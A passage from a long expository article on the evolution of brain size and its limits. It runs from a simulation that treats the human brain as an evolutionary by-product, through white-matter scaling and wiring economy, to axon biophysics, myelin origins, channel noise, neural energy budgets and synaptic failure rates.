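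The model is also inaccurate about childhood. The main spurt of brain growth comes later than in real infants, and another occurs shortly before adolescence, which pooled measurements of real children do not show. Girls in the 2024 version become fertile before their last growth spurt, whereas real girls become fertile after it. It is harder to judge whether the model's brain reaches full size too late. Older studies found that children's brains had reached at least 90 percent of adult size by age 5 to 7, but more recent scans suggest that total volume peaks at about 12.

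### Larger brains as a by-product

In the model, brain size has no direct effect on fitness. Every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility is proportional to the mass of her most mature ovarian follicles, the sacs that release eggs. Two females with the same mass of these follicles at every age would therefore be equally fit, even if one had a much larger brain.

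Larger brains evolve because they are genetically correlated with having more follicles later in life. A mutation that directs more energy to a girl's brain leaves less for early reproduction, but by age 30 her greater skill brings in more energy for growing follicles. After ten evolutionary steps, genotypes that produced larger brains at age 20 tended to produce fewer follicles at age 6 and more at age 30. Fewer females survive to reproduce at later ages, but the later gain is large enough to make up for this. When food is harder to find and the benefit of skill declines more slowly, the correlation becomes strong enough for human-sized brains to evolve.

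González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel in the model. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the term from architecture in 1979 for a trait that evolves as a by-product of selection for something else. A spandrel can still be useful, as the brain is here. Finlay and colleagues had already suggested in their work on concerted evolution that a large human brain might be a by-product. Most of their critics thought this unlikely because the brain is complex and uses so much energy, but the simulation shows that it is possible.

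In the model, the rules of growth turn selection for follicles into an increase in brain size. Without these developmental constraints, selection would not favour larger brains. Biologists usually think of such constraints as preventing change, though *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* quotes Gould's view that they can also direct it.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because most biologists would say that selection favours larger brains if a larger brain brings in more food and more food leads to more children. González-Forero calls this total selection, and it mostly favoured larger brains early in the *H. sapiens* simulation. The reasoning that makes the brain a by-product would also make the heart one in any model where only follicles affected fitness directly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the absence of direct selection for brain size follows from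 their assumptions.

They also use "developmental constraint" very broadly, for all the equations that govern growth, including those for how hard it is to get food, so the simulation is not evidence that the way an embryo builds its body made human brains larger. The simulation does contain a constraint in the narrower sense, because by the end of the *H. sapiens* run a slightly smaller brain would have raised fitness but did not evolve, since no gene in the model controls brain size alone.

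González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility. For example, many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and genes associated with skull shape are especially active in the female reproductive system. Like the work on ASPM, this evidence supports a genetic connection, but not the one in the model. In the model, separate genes control the growth of each tissue, and the correlation arises because brains bring in energy.

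### Criticisms and rival models

The assumption of constant survival matters most for the by-product argument. If larger brains also helped people avoid predators or survive famines, selection would favor them directly. González-Forero accepts this and says that later versions could include selection for cognitive ability. The model also assumes that females reproduce by cloning, so it leaves out males, mate choice and the shuffling of genes. All six species start life with the brain and body sizes of modern human newborns, so the model cannot explain changes in growth before birth.

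McElreath praised the 2018 version for making precise predictions that evidence could contradict, but noted that it did not simulate culture. Some of its results also depended on details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction, and researchers have few measurements of how quickly people's skills increase with age. González-Forero and Gardner had described their analysis as a starting point and encouraged others to extend it. The later versions still represent culture only through the slower decline in the benefit of skill.

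*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) gives culture a central role in its model, proposing that selection favoured brains for their ability to store and manage knowledge, including knowledge learned from others. The anthropologist Mark Grabowski concluded in 2016 that selection for larger brains must have driven the growth of both brains and bodies. González-Forero replies that Grabowski's analysis assumed selection on other traits did not matter, and that his own simulation reproduces much of the same history without direct selection for brain size.

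The two results are compatible, because one mechanism can be sufficient in a simulation while another operated in real populations. The model's good fit shows that human-sized brains could evolve through the benefits of skill in getting food, given realistic energy costs, but not that they did. KLI's *New paper* (2025), a summary from the Konrad Lorenz Institute, where González-Forero works, says that confirming the by-product explanation would at least require comparing the model with others that include selection for cognition. That could take hundreds of thousands of runs. Each run took about three days in the 2018 version but takes about four minutes in the current version, so the comparison might now take months instead of centuries.

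Even a better-fitting model of this kind would reveal little about the physical limits on brains. In this model, every kilogram of adult brain uses the same amount of energy for learning and memory, so adult skill is proportional to brain mass. Brain growth stops being worthwhile there only because energy is limited and additional skill becomes less useful. If larger brains have to devote a larger share of their tissue to connections, the model overestimates how much skill they gain from growing.

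## Measurements of wiring cost as brains grow

Larger primate brains devote a larger share of their tissue to connections. Wiring fills space inside the skull, uses energy and delays every signal that travels along it. Ramón y Cajal stated more than a century ago that the branches of nerve cells are laid out to save space, time and matter, as Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues (2016) recall in *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*.

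Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, point out that extra wire pushes neurons further apart, which lengthens the existing wires and delays their signals. An animal that must react within a fixed time then has time for fewer processing steps.

### Connecting everything to everything

If each of N neurons sends a connection to every other neuron, the network has N(N − 1) connections, or about N². A mouse's cortex has about 10 million neurons and a human's about 10 billion. Full connection would therefore take about 100 trillion connections in the mouse and 100 billion billion in the human, which is a million times as many connections for a thousand times as many neurons.

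Wen and Chklovskii calculate that signals cross a fully connected network fastest when its total volume is roughly that of its synapses. At half a cubic micrometre per synapse, a mouse cortex wired this way would fill about 50 cubic centimetres, a hundred times the volume of a mouse's whole brain. A human cortex wired this way would fill about 50 cubic metres, the size of a room. The average signal would take about 50 milliseconds to arrive in the mouse and several seconds in the human.

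Real neurons connect densely only with their neighbours. In Wen and Chklovskii's simplified model of the brain, each neuron can contact about 10,000 nearby neurons and sends one long fibre to a group of neurons elsewhere. The delay along the long fibres is then only about 0.6 milliseconds in the mouse and 20 milliseconds in the human.

These figures come from a short derivation. N fibres of length L and diameter D fill a volume of about NLD². A typical fibre is about as long as the brain is wide, so the volume is also about L³, which gives L = D√N. Signals in myelinated fibres travel at a speed proportional to D. Dividing length by speed cancels D and leaves

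delay ∝ √N

Thicker fibres conduct signals faster, but they enlarge the brain by just enough to cancel the gain. This estimate leaves out the volume of local connections and is reliable only to within a factor of about ten.

Sparse connections can still join distant parts of the brain in a few steps. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) estimates that each small processing unit in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. Two steps could therefore reach up to a million units.

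### How white matter grows

White matter holds the long fibres, so its volume is a rough measure of the resources that long-distance connections require. The blog post *paper a day* (2006) describes the best-known measurement, published in 2000, in which Zhang and Sejnowski compared white and grey matter in mammals from a pygmy shrew to an elephant. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.23, so a tenfold increase in grey matter came with a 17-fold increase in white matter.

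Hofman compared the volumes of grey and white matter with whole-brain volume in monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grew as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241. A brain twice as large therefore has slightly less than twice as much grey matter and about 2.4 times as much white matter. White matter makes up 9 percent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in humans.

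The exponent differs between parts of the brain. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 mammal species and found that white matter grew as grey matter to the power 1.28 in the neocortex but only 1.13 in the cerebellum.

The growth of white matter differs even more between groups of animals when researchers count neurons instead of measuring grey matter. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that white matter volume grew as the number of cortical neurons to the power 2.0 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons thus meant about 100 times as much white matter in rodents, but only 12 times as much in primates. One hemisphere of a capybara's cortex had 153 million neurons and 5.0 cubic centimetres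 of white matter, while one hemisphere of an owl monkey's cortex had 200 million neurons and 1.3 cubic centimetres.

The rodent exponent of 2 arose because the number of fibres grew in proportion to the number of neurons while the fibres also became longer and thicker. It did not come from full connection, which would also give N². In primates the fibres hardly thickened, folding of the cortex kept them short, and a falling share of neurons sent fibres through the white matter. Ventura-Antunes and her colleagues inferred these changes from the number of support cells, which they used as a measure of total fibre length, and they had only five rodent species. The difference in white matter volume is more certain, and it means that two mammals with a similar number of neurons can have very different volumes of white matter.

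Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) found in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* that the proportions of white and grey matter follow from the size and thickness of the cortex, through the same equation that predicts how much the cortex folds. They reject the idea of one rule for all mammals and conclude that evolution has not adjusted the volume of white matter to minimise wiring.

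### Less white matter than the cortex needs

In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* (2021), Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues used brain scans of 14 primate species. The volume of the cerebrum (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem) ranged from 2.6 cubic centimetres in the Senegal galago to 905 in humans. White matter again grew faster than grey, with an exponent of 1.10, although the uncertainty range just includes equal growth. Its share of the cerebrum was 37 percent in the galago and 48 percent in humans. Yet Ardesch and colleagues conclude that white matter fails to keep pace with the surface of the cortex.

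The human cerebrum has about 350 times the volume of the galago's, 450 times the white matter and 140 times the cortical surface, so white matter has outgrown the cerebrum as a whole. A cerebrum 350 times as large is about 7 times as wide, so a fibre that crosses it has to be 7 times as long. If each square centimetre of human cortex sent out as many fibres as in the galago, equally thick and reaching the same fraction of the way across the brain, humans would need about 1,000 times the galago's white matter (140 × 7). They have less than half of that. Keeping direct links between the same share of all pairs of patches of cortex would take nearly 140,000 times the galago's white matter (140 × 140 × 7).

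As expected, a smaller share of cortical regions are directly connected in larger primate brains. Ardesch's team used diffusion MRI, a way to infer the course of nerve fibres from the movement of water along them. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and found direct connections between 52 percent of the possible pairs within each half in the galago, compared with 31 to 37 percent in great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36 percent of the total in the galago and 60 percent in humans. Signals in larger brains also had to pass through more regions to reach their destination.

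The corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, shows the same trend. The galago has one square centimetre of callosal cross-section for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, and humans have one for every 211. This result is more reliable than the others because it does not require tracing fibres with diffusion MRI, which misses some real connections and produces some false ones. For most of the smaller species, the team had only one brain, scanned after death.

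*Conservation of brain connectivity and wiring across the mammalian class* (2020) used the same technique to reconstruct the connections of 123 species, but reached a different conclusion. Its measures of overall connectivity and wiring cost were much the same across mammals. Species with fewer connections between the halves of the brain had better connections within each half. Primates may be unusual, as they are in the growth of their white matter, but no one has shown that this explains the disagreement.

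Differences between people fit the idea that long connections become harder to sustain as brains grow. In the 1990s, Ringo and colleagues trained simulated networks with two halves to tell patterns apart, then cut the connections between the halves. Performance fell more in the model of a small brain than in the model of a large one, whose halves had come to work more independently. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, looked for the same trend in scans of 138 people. Those with larger brains had more connections within each half, but only marginally more between the halves.

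### Whether brains save as much wire as they could

One way to test whether a brain's layout minimizes wiring is to rearrange its parts, keeping the same connections, and see whether the total length of wire falls. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, did this for 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and 95 areas of the macaque cortex. Their program repeatedly exchanged the positions of three parts, using a local search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. It found layouts with 48 percent less wire for the worm and 32 percent less for the macaque.

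Some of these savings are unrealistic. Cortical areas differ greatly in size, and swapping a small one with a large one would displace the areas between them. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the saving in the macaque fell to 12.5 percent. Moving a worm's neuron closer to the neurons it connects to could also move it farther from the muscle or sense organ it serves.

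Earlier researchers had reported that the nervous systems of the worm and the macaque were already laid out optimally. They had examined far fewer parts, such as the worm's 11 clusters of neurons or 11 areas at the front of the macaque's cortex, which left fewer chances to find an improvement. They had also mostly considered which parts were neighbours instead of measuring distances.

In the macaque, 29 percent of possible swaps of two brain areas would shorten the wiring. If fitness depended only on wire length, and a mutation could swap any two areas, the macaque's brain would not be at a local peak. Neither condition is likely to hold, because some of the extra wire is useful and development may be unable to make such swaps.

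To find out what the extra wire does, Kaiser and Hilgetag left the parts in place and replaced the connections with the shortest ones possible. This saved up to 90 percent of the wire, but signals then had to pass through many more parts to cross the network. The real networks had close to the smallest possible number of steps, but so did networks with random connections. The comparison shows that long fibres provide shortcuts, but not that selection favoured each of them for that reason.

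In *The Wiring Economy Principle*, Raj and Chen (2011) found a similar result in human brains, using diffusion MRI of 14 people. When they kept the brain regions in place and shuffled the connections, almost every shuffled network needed more wire than the real one. Programs designed to save wire could produce networks that needed less than the real brain, but those networks had longer routes or fell into separate pieces.

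Raj and Chen then kept the connections fixed and let the regions move over the surface of a sphere. Whatever random arrangement they started from, the layout with the least wire put the lobes of the brain in roughly their real positions, although regions within a lobe were often out of place. The resemblance disappeared when they randomly changed 5 percent of the connections. They concluded that the brain's connections determine its anatomy. The argument may be partly circular, because diffusion MRI detects short connections more easily than long ones, so a map of the connections already contains information about which regions are close together.

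The separation of grey and white matter may also save time. Wen and Chklovskii compared a brain that mixes long fibres evenly among its local circuits with one that gathers them into bundles. In the mixed brain, long fibres push neighbouring neurons apart and slow the signals between them. Thicker local wires would not solve this, because signal speed in these unmyelinated wires rises more slowly than their thickness. Bundling the long fibres keeps neighbours close, although connections between neurons beside a bundle have to go around it.

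Wen and Chklovskii used the number of local connections and the thickness of the wires to calculate that the best thickness for a layer of grey matter is about 1 millimetre, close to that of real cortex. They also predicted that the thickness would grow as brain volume to the power 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with a measured value of about 0.11. These are good matches for so simple a model, but it assumes that the number of connections is fixed and that the goal is to keep delays short. It therefore explains why separating grey and white matter suits a brain made of these wires. It does not show that the wires themselves are good.

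### Complete wiring diagrams

Researchers can now study wiring without scans that blur thousands of fibres together. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), complete wiring diagrams exist for *C. elegans* and for the brain of the fruit fly larva, and reconstructions of the adult fly cover its brain and nerve cord. The adult brain map in *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (2026) has 139,255 neurons and 80.2 million synaptic contacts. Even if every contact joined a different pair of neurons, the brain would have only 0.4 percent of the possible connections.

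That analysis also estimated how well distance alone explains which neurons connect. In the mushroom body, a region for learning, specific partnerships mattered more than closeness, so even a brain smaller than a pinhead uses wiring to connect particular distant neurons.

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared a model of the fly's visual system, built from its measured connections, with randomised versions. Some of these were more accurate at a visual task, but they had many more long connections and much more wire in total. Versions with the same amount of wire and the same mix of lengths were consistently slightly less accurate than the real layout. This is good evidence that the fly's wiring is efficient for the amount of wire it uses, but it doesn't show that the wiring is the best possible, because random rearrangements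 are a much weaker test than a network designed for the task would be.

### Hofman's estimate of the largest useful brain

Hofman argues that a primate brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain. He starts from his measurements of how grey and white matter grow. Subtracting both from the volume V of the whole brain leaves the parts outside the neocortex, such as the cerebellum and brainstem:

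remaining volume = V − aV^0.985 − bV^1.241

where a and b are constants fitted to living primates. Because the last exponent is greater than 1, each additional cubic centimetre of brain contains more white matter than the one before. At 3,575 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring take up all further growth. The remaining parts reach their largest volume there, 366 cubic centimetres, and then shrink, until at about 8,750 there is no room for them at all. Hofman takes the shrinkage as a sign that the brain would become worse at integrating information.

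The calculation's main weakness is that it does not measure processing. Grey matter in the cortex continues to grow beyond the supposed peak, and Hofman does not show that the loss elsewhere would outweigh this gain.

The peak is also very sensitive to the measurements. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent a margin of plus or minus 0.02. If the fitted line is held fixed at a brain volume of 100 cubic centimetres, varying the exponent within that margin moves the peak between about 2,500 and 5,400 cubic centimetres. The line also implies that white matter makes up about 41 percent of a human brain, more than the 35 percent Hofman reports, so it may overestimate the wiring in larger brains.

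Finally, Hofman assumes that the design stays the same as the brain grows, though he grants that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. Other mammals depart from the primate pattern. A sperm whale's brain has a volume of about 8,000 cubic centimetres. If it followed Hofman's lines, it would have almost no room for a cerebellum or brainstem, but it has both.

Two other estimates that Hofman cites are in the same range. Prothero and Sundsten calculated that beyond 2,800 cubic centimetres, deeper folding would narrow the openings through which fibres enter and leave the folds of the cortex. Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing from the number of connections and the speed of axons. They estimated that the best size is about twice that of the human brain, and that human brains perform 20 to 30 percent below the maximum. They also found that heat and energy supply alone would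 probably not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. All three estimates assume human-type neurons and layout. Together they make it plausible that enlarging this kind of brain brings diminishing returns, but the figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres deserves little confidence.

Even if the figure is right, human brains are well below it. Wiring would then reduce the benefit of further growth, but it wouldn't explain why growth stopped where it did. The food a brain needs and the years it takes to grow are more likely reasons.

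### Which costs belong to the layout

Some of these costs apply to any network in three-dimensional space, whatever it is made of. Its parts take up room, so adding more increases the distances between them, and signals take time to travel those distances. Linking every pair of N parts directly requires about N² junctions. A large enough network therefore either lacks most direct links or has great bulk and long delays.

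The amount of wiring a network needs depends on its design. If every link in a fully connected human cortex needed its own fibre, one micrometre thick, the fibres crossing the middle would have a combined cross-section of about 50 square kilometres. Wen and Chklovskii's fully connected cortex would fit in a room because each axon branches and serves many synapses. Their rule that delay grows with √N likewise depends on how an axon's conduction speed rises with its thickness. The exponents for white matter differ between rodents and primates, and between the cortex and the cerebellum, so they describe inherited layouts rather than a physical limit.

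Tests of placement are similarly limited because they take the brain's parts and connections as given. A test that required a giraffe's laryngeal nerve to loop around the artery could show that the nerve is as short as possible. A brain could likewise have its regions in nearly the best positions and still have slow fibres, unnecessary connections or a poor overall plan.

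## Biophysics of inherited nerve cells

The speed and reliability of a nerve fibre's signals depend on the nerve cell itself. Animals with neurons all use much the same signalling parts, which are older than brains. In 2011 Benjamin Liebeskind and colleagues reported that single-celled relatives of animals have sodium channels of the same family as those in neurons. A limit set by such parts may be physical, or it may persist only because no lineage has replaced the parts.

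### How an axon carries a signal

A neuron pumps sodium ions out and potassium ions in, and at rest its inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Its membrane contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that opens or closes depending on the voltage. When the voltage at one point rises past a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in and the voltage rises further. Some of this current flows along the inside of the axon and brings the next stretch to its threshold. Potassium channels then open and let potassium out, which restores the resting voltage. The travelling pulse is called an action potential, or spike. It does not fade with distance, because each stretch of axon renews it, but each renewal takes time.

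The speed depends largely on how quickly the current can charge the membrane ahead, as Hartline and Colman (2007) explain in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*. Suppose that in a fixed time the current charges a length L of an axon of diameter d. The current that can flow that far is proportional to the axon's cross-section divided by the length, or d²/L. The area of membrane it has to charge is proportional to dL. Balancing the two gives L² ∝ d, so

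speed ∝ √d

To double its speed, a bare axon has to be four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-section.

Myelin changes this relationship. Support cells wrap the axon in many layers of fatty membrane and leave small gaps, called nodes of Ranvier, which contain most of the sodium channels. The layers reduce both leakage and the charge needed to raise the voltage between nodes, so the current quickly reaches the next node and triggers a new spike there. Wider axons have proportionately more layers, which keeps the charge needed for each millimetre about the same at any width. The balance is then between d²/L and L, which gives

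speed ∝ d

This simple version ignores the nodes, whose membrane also needs charging, but the rule holds over a wide range of sizes. In *The acquisition of myelin* (2016), Zalc estimates that myelin becomes worthwhile above a width of about 1 micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre.

For axons a few micrometres wide or more, myelin makes signals at least ten times faster. A bare axon would have to be 100 times as wide to become ten times faster. Zalc cites a calculation that without myelin, a human spinal cord would need to be about a metre wide to carry signals at 50 metres per second. He does not give the working, but the figure matches a 100-fold widening of the real cord, which is roughly a centimetre wide. The squid's giant axon, which has no myelin, is about half a millimetre wide and carries signals at about 20 metres per second, so a bare axon would have to be about 3 millimetres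 wide to reach 50. A cord a metre wide would hold about 90,000 axons of that size. The human cord has millions of fibres, so a metre would be enough only if most of them stayed slow.

### Where myelin evolved

Jawed vertebrates, from sharks to humans, have myelin, but lampreys and hagfish, the only living jawless vertebrates, do not. Zalc and his colleagues looked for the origin of myelin in fossil skulls that preserve the passages the nerves ran through. In placoderms, early jawed fish that lived about 425 million years ago, the nerve to the eye muscles was about ten times as long as in jawless fish of similar size, but no thicker. Zalc infers that it had myelin, because a bare nerve of that length would have carried signals too slowly. The evidence is indirect, and the University of Hawaii's *Myelin Phylogeny and Evolution* points out that myelin could have arisen in several earlier groups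 that are now extinct.

Earthworms, some shrimps and some copepods (tiny crustaceans) also have myelin. *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit* estimates that it evolved four times. Vertebrate myelin winds around the axon in a spiral, while crustacean myelin forms closed rings. Penaeid shrimps have the fastest axons known, at just over 200 metres per second, twice the vertebrate record. Current flows through a wide space between the axon and its sheath as if the axon filled that space. But these fibres are about 120 micrometres wide, at least eight times as wide as the thickest human axons Zalc describes, so a brain would have room for very few of them.

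Squid and octopuses rely on wide axons for rapid escape, and according to Zalc, biologists have not reported myelin in them. It is unclear why they never evolved it, since doing so does not seem to require crossing a fitness valley. Hartline and Colman report a prediction that sealing random patches of membrane, covering half of an axon's surface in total, would make signals travel about 20 percent faster, so even a crude sheath should help. They knew of no living animal with an intermediate form. Since then, *Glial-dependent clustering of voltage-gated ion channels in Drosophila precedes myelin formation* has reported that support cells in fruit flies help gather ion channels into clusters, an arrangement that myelinated axons require.

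Being unable to make cholesterol does not prevent an animal from having myelin. Myelin contains a lot of cholesterol, which most invertebrates cannot make, as *Penaeid shrimp genome provides insights into benthic adaptation and frequent molting* notes. Shrimps and earthworms have to get theirs from food, yet they have myelin. Squid may lack myelin because the right mutations never occurred, or because it would have brought them little benefit. A squid needs only a few very fast fibres to escape from predators, and its giant axons already provide them. In either case, the slowness of its other axons does not reflect a physical limit on nerve cells.

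Myelin may have evolved to save energy rather than to speed up signals. Hartline and Colman say that it makes restoring the ions after a spike several hundred times more efficient, and *Proposed evolutionary changes in the role of myelin* suggests that it mainly saved energy until predators became more dangerous about 250 million years ago. However, Julia Harris and David Attwell calculated in 2012 that in the brain's white matter, myelin-making cells usually use more energy to maintain their own resting voltage than myelin saves on spikes.

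Even with myelin, the current inside an axon flows through salty fluid, which conducts far worse than metal. Living things can make better conductors. In 2019 Filip Meysman and colleagues reported that cable bacteria, which form long filaments in seabed mud, contain fibres that conduct electricity over a thousand times better than the fluid in an axon. According to the equations for a bare axon, signals would travel about 30 times faster if the interior conducted a thousand times better and nothing else changed. The bacteria use their fibres to move electrons for their metabolism, and nobody knows whether a neuron could connect such a fibre to its ion channels. Still, the fluid core of an axon seems to be more an inherited feature than a physical limit on how well living tissue can conduct.

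### A viral sequence in the control of myelin

Chance may have affected how vertebrates make myelin. In *A retroviral link to vertebrate myelination*, Ghosh, Gois De Almeida and colleagues (2024) found that rodents need RNA from a DNA sequence of viral origin to make it. Retroviruses copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. If one infects a cell that produces eggs or sperm, the animal's descendants can inherit the viral sequence. The RNA attaches to a protein called SOX10, and together they switch on the gene for myelin basic protein, which holds the layers of the myelin sheath tightly together. According to Science News' *Ancient viruses helped speedy nerves evolve*, rats, zebrafish and frogs made less myelin basic protein when the team reduced the amount of this RNA.

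Sequence comparisons suggest that the kind of infection that made large vertebrate brains possible happened more than once. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Oligodendrogenesis in Evolution, Development and Adulthood*, explain that the team compared the sequences in 22 jawed species and found that copies within a species were more alike than copies from different species. A single infection in a common ancestor would normally leave related copies scattered across species, so the team concluded that different lineages had acquired the sequence separately.

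If so, today's sequences cannot explain how myelin began, because the ancestors of these species presumably had myelin before the infections. The viral RNA may have replaced something else that did the same job. Alternatively, one old infection could look like many recent ones, because repeated sequences in a genome sometimes overwrite one another. But even a single infection would not make myelin a fluke, because earthworms and shrimps have it without the viral sequence. The virus is better evidence that chance can determine which parts a lineage uses, and that the lineage can come to depend on them.

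### Noise in thin axons

Most axons in the brain's local circuits are very thin and lack myelin. Those that connect nearby cells in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres wide. If they were 0.1 micrometres wide, nine times as many would fit in the same cross-section, but ion channels opening at random would make them almost useless.

Heat keeps proteins in constant motion, so a sodium channel sometimes opens when there is no signal. The resulting current has little effect in a wide axon but changes the voltage more in a thin one, which has much higher resistance. By the standard equations for a long cable, the change in voltage caused by a small steady current is proportional to 1/d^1.5, where d is the axon's diameter. The change is about 32 times greater in an axon 0.1 micrometres wide than in one 1 micrometre wide.

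Recording from inside such thin axons is very difficult, so researchers have simulated them channel by channel. Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, found that in axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, one open channel could trigger a spike. These axons produced more than five false spikes per second. Doubling or halving the channel density did not remove the effect.

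Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated spikes travelling along axons with squid or rodent ion channels. A squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average width of an important group of fibres in the cerebellum, produced about one false spike per second. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes a related study in which the rate of false spikes crossed one every 50 seconds at widths between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres. Mammalian axons crossed it at the lower end of this range.

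Noise also made the timing of real spikes less precise. Faisal and Laughlin gave the 0.2-micrometre axon the same input 60 times. Near the start of the axon, the timing of a spike varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.38 milliseconds, which grew to about 0.6 milliseconds 2 millimetres further on. The information carried by each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6 over the same distance. But fewer than 1 percent of spikes failed to arrive, even in the thinnest axons, and axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

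The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide, which supports these simulations. The cutoff is not exact, because the rate of false spikes also depends on an axon's length, as O'Donnell and van Rossum found in *Spontaneous action potentials and neural coding in unmyelinated axons*. Faisal and Laughlin varied the temperature and the properties of the channels and membrane, most of them by 50 percent in each direction, and found that the noise remained wherever the axon still worked.

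This is close to a physical limit for any axon with channels like these. Heat makes some random channel openings unavoidable, but an axon with many weaker channels would be less noisy because each opening would pass less current. Nobody knows whether evolution could produce channels weak enough to make much thinner axons practical. Above the limit, the best width is a trade-off, since a thinner axon saves space and energy but is slower and noisier.

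### Energy and firing rates

After each spike, the neuron has to pump sodium back out. For every three sodium ions it removes, the pump uses one molecule of ATP, which carries energy within cells. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin added up such costs for rodents, using measurements of cells and synapses. They estimated that a neuron firing four spikes per second uses about 3.3 billion ATP molecules per second, including the needs of its support cells. Spikes accounted for 47 percent of this, and the effects of the chemical signal glutamate on receiving neurons for another 34 percent. Maintaining the resting voltage took only 13 percent. In round numbers, their budget is

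ATP per second = 440 million + 710 million × spikes per second

Doubling the average firing rate from four to eight spikes per second would raise energy use by about 87 percent. Attwell and Laughlin concluded that brains save energy by representing information with no more than about 15 percent of their neurons at once.

The limit seems to be tighter in people, whose neurons are larger and use more energy. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Individual neurons can fire much faster, but perhaps fewer than 1 percent can be highly active at once.

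These budgets depend on uncertain assumptions. Attwell and Laughlin assumed, based on work on squid axons, that a spike moves four times the minimum amount of sodium. In 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger found that certain axons in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, move only about 1.3 times the minimum. If all the axons in the rodent budget were this efficient, the same energy would support about six spikes per second instead of four. Using ion channels therefore doesn't require the waste seen in squid.

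Cell size also affects how efficiently a neuron encodes information. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, Sengupta, Faisal and colleagues (2013) simulated simple round cells with squid-type channels. At 50 spikes per second, a cell 8 micrometres wide carried 3.5 bits per spike, compared with 1.5 bits for a cell 2 micrometres wide. But the larger cell had 16 times as much membrane, and energy use grew almost in proportion to membrane area, so many small cells carried more information for the same energy than a few large ones.

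Limited energy mainly reflects a trade-off. An animal could sustain a higher firing rate if it ate more or used less energy in other organs, provided that its blood could deliver enough sugar and oxygen to the brain. The energy used by each spike is harder to classify, because it depends on inherited pumps and channels, and nobody has shown how little energy a spike could use while remaining fast and reliable.

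### Synapses that often fail

When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse may release a packet of chemical signal or nothing. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a typical synapse in the cortex releases a packet for only one spike in four. In their energy budget, each neuron has about 8,000 outgoing synapses. Making all of them reliable, so that each responded to every spike, would multiply the neuron's total energy use by about 2.2.

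Making synapses more reliable might bring little benefit. Suppose one neuron makes five synapses on another, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of releasing a packet of neurotransmitter when the first neuron spikes. At least one synapse releases a packet for 76 percent of spikes (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76), and the average is 1.25 packets per spike. Perfectly reliable synapses would release five packets per spike, quadrupling the energy used at these synapses to transmit the remaining 24 percent of spikes.

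William Levy and Robert Baxter made a more general argument in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures* (2002). A neuron receives thousands of inputs but has only one output, which can carry a limited amount of information. If the inputs together provide more than the output can pass on, the neuron can lose some of them without much harm. They calculated that the most economical failure rate is about

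f = 4^(−H)

where H is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the output can carry in one short time slot at its average firing rate. If a neuron fires in 5 percent of its time slots, H is about 0.29 and the best failure rate is about 67 percent. This is similar to the rates found in real synapses, although the calculation assumes that selection favours the most information for the energy used.

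Synapses between nerves and muscles are far more reliable than those in the cortex. They release many packets at once and hardly ever fail in healthy animals. Cells can build reliable synapses where failure would be dangerous, so the failures in the cortex result from neither a physical limit nor an inherited defect that evolution cannot correct. Economy is a good explanation, but unreliability may also help with learning, or may result from synapses being small because space is short.

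Some of the variation at synapses begins in the axon. The shape of a spike affects how much chemical signal a synapse releases. Neishabouri and Faisal (2014), in *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, simulated axons 0.2 micrometres wide and found that channel noise changed the height and width of spikes as they travelled. They estimated that this noise alone could account for half of the variation in response size at synapses in the cerebellum. Thicker axons could reduce this variation, but they would take up more space.

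### Denser brains in birds

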